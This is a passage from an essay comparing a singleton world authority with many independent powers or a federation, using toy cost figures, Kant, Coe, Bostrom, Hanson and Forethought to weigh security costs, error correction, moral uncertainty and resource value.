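Bostrom argued that some coordination problems may be unsolvable in a world with many independent agencies at the top. Two of his examples, arms races and a race to settle space that uses up the cosmic commons, are wasteful even if nobody fights. A singleton could stop everyone at once, for example by assigning every star system to an owner before anyone launched a probe, so that nobody would gain by arriving first.

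In a 1998 mailing-list message, Bostrom wrote that the idea of a singleton had more to do with "global efficiency" than with unity of mind. He considered a wasteful race for space incompatible with a singleton. But he added that the idea did not specify what the resources should be used for, so it addresses w and leaves q open. An authority with firm control can also choose to waste resources, as the Tokugawa shoguns did when they made Japan's lords spend heavily on travel and second households.

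Coordination could also raise q, possibly by far more than it saves on arms. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes people who can spend resources on simulations of themselves or on creating happy, flourishing people. Everyone values the flourishing people, but each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much per unit and doesn't care about anyone else's. If a million such people act separately, they all choose simulations. If they agree to spend everything on flourishing people, each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, so each is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

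The example's result depends on invented numbers, and with equal shares the gain disappears if fewer than a thousand people join. But even a 5 percent gain of this kind would outweigh security costs of 3 percent.

Such a deal requires enforcement, because each person would do better if only everyone else contributed. Forethought suggests that the enforcers it would put aboard every probe could police deals between distant places and perhaps collect taxes for shared projects. Without them, someone on Earth who made a bargain with someone in Andromeda could not easily tell what the other party's computers were running. If news of cheating took two million years to arrive, the honest party would have kept its side of the bargain all that time.

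### When peace costs more than war

Another argument for unity is that an armed peace can be worse than a war that ends the rivalry. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant complained that standing armies threaten other states by always being ready for war, and drive them to compete in numbers without limit. Eventually, he wrote, the cost of peace becomes "more oppressive than that of a short war", and states attack to escape it. He therefore wanted to abolish standing armies over time, but he favored a federation of free states over a world government.

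The political scientist Andrew Coe argued in *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012) that rivals will fight if they expect peace to cost more than war, where the cost of war includes any peacetime expenses that would continue afterward. For example, suppose two equal rivals share an income of 100, and arms would take 30 of it in peacetime while a war would take 20. With an even chance of winning the remaining 80, each expects 40 from fighting. Peace leaves only 70 to divide, so at least one must get less than 40 and will prefer war.

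Coe's main example is the Iraq War. After 1991 the United States contained Iraq with sanctions, nearby bases, no-fly zones and inspections. Coe argues that the United States invaded in 2003 because containment had come to seem more expensive than war. Coe concludes that in such cases a war can leave both sides better off on average than continued peace.

The same reasoning can favor separation. Coe attributes the American War of Independence to the cost of British "predation", which extracted wealth from the colonies and discouraged production. On this account, the colonists fought to leave a common authority because staying under it had become too expensive.

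The resources spent on rivalry are an argument for unity by conquest only if the war uses few resources and the unity lasts. Suppose rivalry takes 3 percent of output a year, a victor would spend 1 percent on control, and the war would use up ten years' output. Unity would save 2 percent a year, so it would take 500 years to make up for the war. If a province breaks away after 200 years and the rivalry returns, unity will have saved only four of the ten years' output that the war used.

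Leaders can misjudge both conditions. American forces defeated Saddam Hussein's government within weeks, but an insurgency followed. The troops stayed until 2011, and some returned in 2014 to fight the Islamic State. Coe's explanation can still hold, because it concerns the costs that leaders expected, but the war is a reason to distrust such expectations as a guide to action.

Strong defenses weaken the argument further. If rivalry used a thousandth of output and control used a hundredth, the powers would have fewer resources left after a war than under continued rivalry, even if the war itself used no resources.

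Coe also points out that peace without the expensive precautions would be better than either armed peace or war, so an agreement that achieved such a peace would save more than a victory would.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argued that agents with different values may expect more from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight, especially if each additional resource is worth less to them than the last. Consider a power that owns half of everything and would value the other half only half as much. If its own half is worth 1, a war that gives it an even chance of everything or nothing is worth 0.75. If value rises evenly within each half, the power would prefer armed peace unless arms took more than a quarter of its resources, even if the war used no resources.

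### Who corrects mistakes?

A government can use resources badly without being tyrannical. Bostrom listed several ways other states limit the damage. They can overtake a stagnant state or intervene in it, take in its emigrants, develop technologies it later adopts, and give its reformers an example to follow. If a singleton were badly run, there would be no other states to do these things.

A singleton can easily lose more by correcting bad policies slowly than it saves on security. Suppose every government adopts a policy once a century that cuts output by 20 percent. If independent powers notice that their neighbors are doing better and drop the policy after ten years, they lose 2 percent of output on average. If a singleton takes 50 years to notice and drop it, it loses 10 percent. The extra 8 percent is four times the 2 percent it saves when w = 3 percent and c = 1 percent.

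This advantage of independent powers is smaller when defenses are strong and distances are long. A power that nobody can conquer can keep a bad policy indefinitely, and news of a better one would take 2.5 million years to arrive from Andromeda. Bostrom also noted that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies within itself to preserve some of these checks.

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* emphasizes that people harmed by a world government could not emigrate, or "vote with their feet". It also argues that voters, who already know too little about their national governments, would be even less able to supervise a world government. The emigration argument applies most strongly on Earth, because leaving a galaxy would be hard whoever governed it.

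Hanson expects a government without rivals to go wrong gradually. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he argues that weak governments used to leave more room for competition, which kept cultures adaptive in the biological sense. Stronger governance lets a society function with less competition, so its culture can drift further into dysfunction.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries that a world government might rot, commit "civilizational suicide" or forbid the settlement of space. He considers present forms of government too incompetent at that scale to last long. But he thinks his own proposal, futarchy, which chooses policies through betting markets on their effects, could make a world government competent. If people gave it the goal of preserving itself and pleasing its residents, it might suppress every rival while the population shrank comfortably toward extinction. In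 *Our Likely Future Filter*, he adds that once innovation had run out, such a government would only have to maintain its capacities and control, and would not need to be flexible.

How much this matters depends on what one wants from a culture. Competition favors cultures that survive and spread, but those cultures may not be good to live in. Hanson himself says he knows of no more promising remedy for cultural drift than better governance, if people use it to counter drift.

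His worry about settlement is harder to dismiss, because a permanent ban would leave nearly all reachable resources unused. With w = 3 percent and c = 1 percent, a 2 percent chance of such a ban is enough to cancel the singleton's advantage.

### Variety when nobody knows what is best

Kant wanted peace to come from a balance of powers in vigorous competition, and contrasted this with despotism "on the graveyard of freedom". One modern reason to value variety is moral uncertainty, or not knowing which goals are worth pursuing.

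Suppose there are ten equally promising ways to use resources, but only one has any value. A singleton that chooses one of them has a 10 percent chance of putting everything to good use. If ten equal powers each choose a different one, exactly a tenth of all resources goes to good use. Both arrangements have the same expected value for someone who values well-used resources in proportion to their amount. Someone who would be satisfied with a tenth should strongly prefer the ten powers.

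A singleton could get the same result by dividing its resources among the ten uses, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives reasons to doubt that it would. A majority might ban things that only a minority values, and a small ruling group might not include anyone with the right view. If one person in a thousand holds that view, a group of ten rulers picked at random has a 1 percent chance of including someone who does, while a group of 5,000 has a 99 percent chance.

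People with different views can sometimes share resources at almost no loss. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a pleasant future on a modest scale, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. Two groups that each want all the resources for different purposes would have much less to gain from a deal.

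Having many independent groups also creates more opportunities for threats. A group that does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless another group gave up resources. If bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats could destroy much of the future's value. This lowers q for independent powers. But Forethought is unsure whether a legal system that prevented such threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone, so a singleton might not solve the problem either.

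### Who collects the savings?

A singleton can increase total resources and still leave most of the former powers poorer. Suppose ten powers each produce 10 units and lose a tenth of that to security costs, so each keeps 9. A singleton that spends 1 percent of the same output on control would have 99 units to distribute. If the power that ends up ruling takes 30, the other nine get about 7.7 each, less than the 9 they kept before. They gain only if the ruler takes less than 18.

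Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that the first project to build AI capable of superhuman progress might become powerful enough to turn into a world government. If a company ran the project, control could pass to its chief executive or largest shareholders. Forethought sees this as a reason to prefer a coalition of democratic countries, since several governments could resist any one member that became authoritarian.

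Forethought calculates that replacing one ruler with a hundred million represented people increases representation by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. This measures the diversity of views among those in charge, which may be enough for someone concerned about moral uncertainty. People outside the coalition have less reason to be reassured, because they would depend on its promises to share the benefits and respect their countries' sovereignty.

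### How much does a lost galaxy matter?

The formula assumes that twice the resources bring twice the value, so small percentages matter a great deal. *No easy eutopia*, an essay on what the best possible future would require, estimates that civilization could affect 20 billion galaxies. A singleton that saved 2 percent of all resources would save the equivalent of 400 million galaxies.

Other views give much less weight to additional resources. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler argues that a logarithmic scale often suits large quantities better. On that scale every doubling has the same value, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

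The next table shows, under each of the two views, how much worse a singleton could use its resources before coordination became the better option. It assumes a civilization that holds the roughly 10^22 stars in the reachable universe. The logarithmic column sets the value of a single star at zero and multiplies the logarithm of the number of stars by q.

| Costs of each order | Value proportional to resources | Logarithmic value |
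|---|---|---|
| w = 3%, c = 1% | 2% | 0.04% |
| w = 50%, c = 5% | 47% | 1.3% |

For someone whose values are logarithmic in resources, losing half of them matters less than a 2 percent difference in how well each order uses what is left (q). Such a person should choose between coordination and a singleton almost entirely on q. If value instead has a ceiling that one well-run galaxy would nearly reach, losing a few percent of the universe hardly matters.

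Waste can still matter when value has a ceiling. "No easy eutopia" points out that if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, including any distant aliens, humanity's contribution is probably a tiny part of the total. Over such a small range, value rises almost linearly with resources, so someone with this view should care about lost resources almost in proportion to their amount.

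Some views limit how much value good things can add but not how much bad things can subtract. On one such view, spending as little as one part in 10^22 of all resources on bad things would prevent a mostly great future. Someone who accepts that view should worry far more about threats and cruelty than about arms budgets.

### Federations, property rules and arms limits

A singleton also has to do better than the best alternative short of one. The invented figures below, given as shares of all resources, illustrate how much of the saving other arrangements might achieve.

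| Order | Arms and sensors | Avoiding exposed designs | Racing | Enforcement | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent powers | 4% | 3% | 3% | 0% | 10% |
| Arms limits | 1% | 3% | 3% | 0.2% | 7.2% |
| Arms limits and a property rule | 1% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Federation | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Singleton | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% |

In this example, the singleton can use resources up to 7 percent less well than unrestrained rivals and still be the better option, but only up to 0.5 percent less well than the federation.

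Arms limits do not stop powers from racing to claim space. Preventing that race requires a rule for dividing unclaimed space. According to a Foresight Institute summary of a discussion with David Friedman and James Bennett, property rights encourage people to take care of things and put them to their most valuable use, but someone has to monitor and enforce those rights. Courts on Earth could do this as long as the space economy depended on Earth. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids nations to claim territory in space but does not say how to divide the resources there.

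Strong defenses make a property rule easy to maintain once the rightful owners have settled, but hard to enforce against squatters. If defenders have a hundred-to-one advantage, the rightful owner of a star system would have to spend its whole value to evict a squatter who had spent 1 percent of that value on fortifications. Powers therefore have to enforce the rule before settlers launch or send the means of enforcement with them. The rule matters mostly until settlers have claimed everything within reach, so powers might need to coordinate closely for only part of their history. Hanson likewise expected settlers' behavior to depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during "a crucial era".

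A federation could handle both arms and property while its members kept small forces and the right to leave. Strong defenses let members secure that right at little expense. But they would also protect a member that left to break the rules, so the federation would have to rely on inspection and on benefits that members would lose by leaving.

Forethought's coalition of democracies is one possible design. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because otherwise a country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The share would reflect the country's size, so that a hundred small countries could not outvote the large ones. The first arrangement would expire after a set number of years, as the satellite organization Intelsat's founding agreement did, so that members could design a permanent one once they knew more.

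The line between a federation and a singleton is not sharp. A federation that can prevent any threat to its supremacy meets Bostrom's definition of a singleton even if its members run nearly all their own affairs, but a league whose members can leave and defend themselves does not.

### Can only a singleton remove some costs?

Each kind of security cost has a partial remedy that leaves several powers independent. Arms limits reduce weapons, and a property rule reduces racing. The remaining cost is the shields, hidden reserves and dispersed habitats that each power keeps as insurance, because no promise can eliminate the risk that another power will break its word.

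Neighbors a few light years apart probably need the most insurance, because they have less time to rearm after detecting a breach. Enforcers in every star system could remove much of that need by stopping anyone from building weapons. If all the enforcers followed the same rules and nobody could overrule them, they would amount to a singleton. This is the most plausible case of a security cost that only a singleton can remove.

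Even then, part of the cost would return, because the enforcers would need resources to guard against rebellion and their subjects might hide reserves in case the enforcers malfunctioned. If insurance took 0.5 percent of output and the enforcers took 1 percent, replacing the insurance with enforcers would use more output than it saved.

A singleton cannot remove the cost of guarding against powers outside its reach. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with observing that the problem of competition returns whenever civilizations from different planets meet. A singleton that expected such a meeting would still have reason to maintain defenses and claim space before others did.
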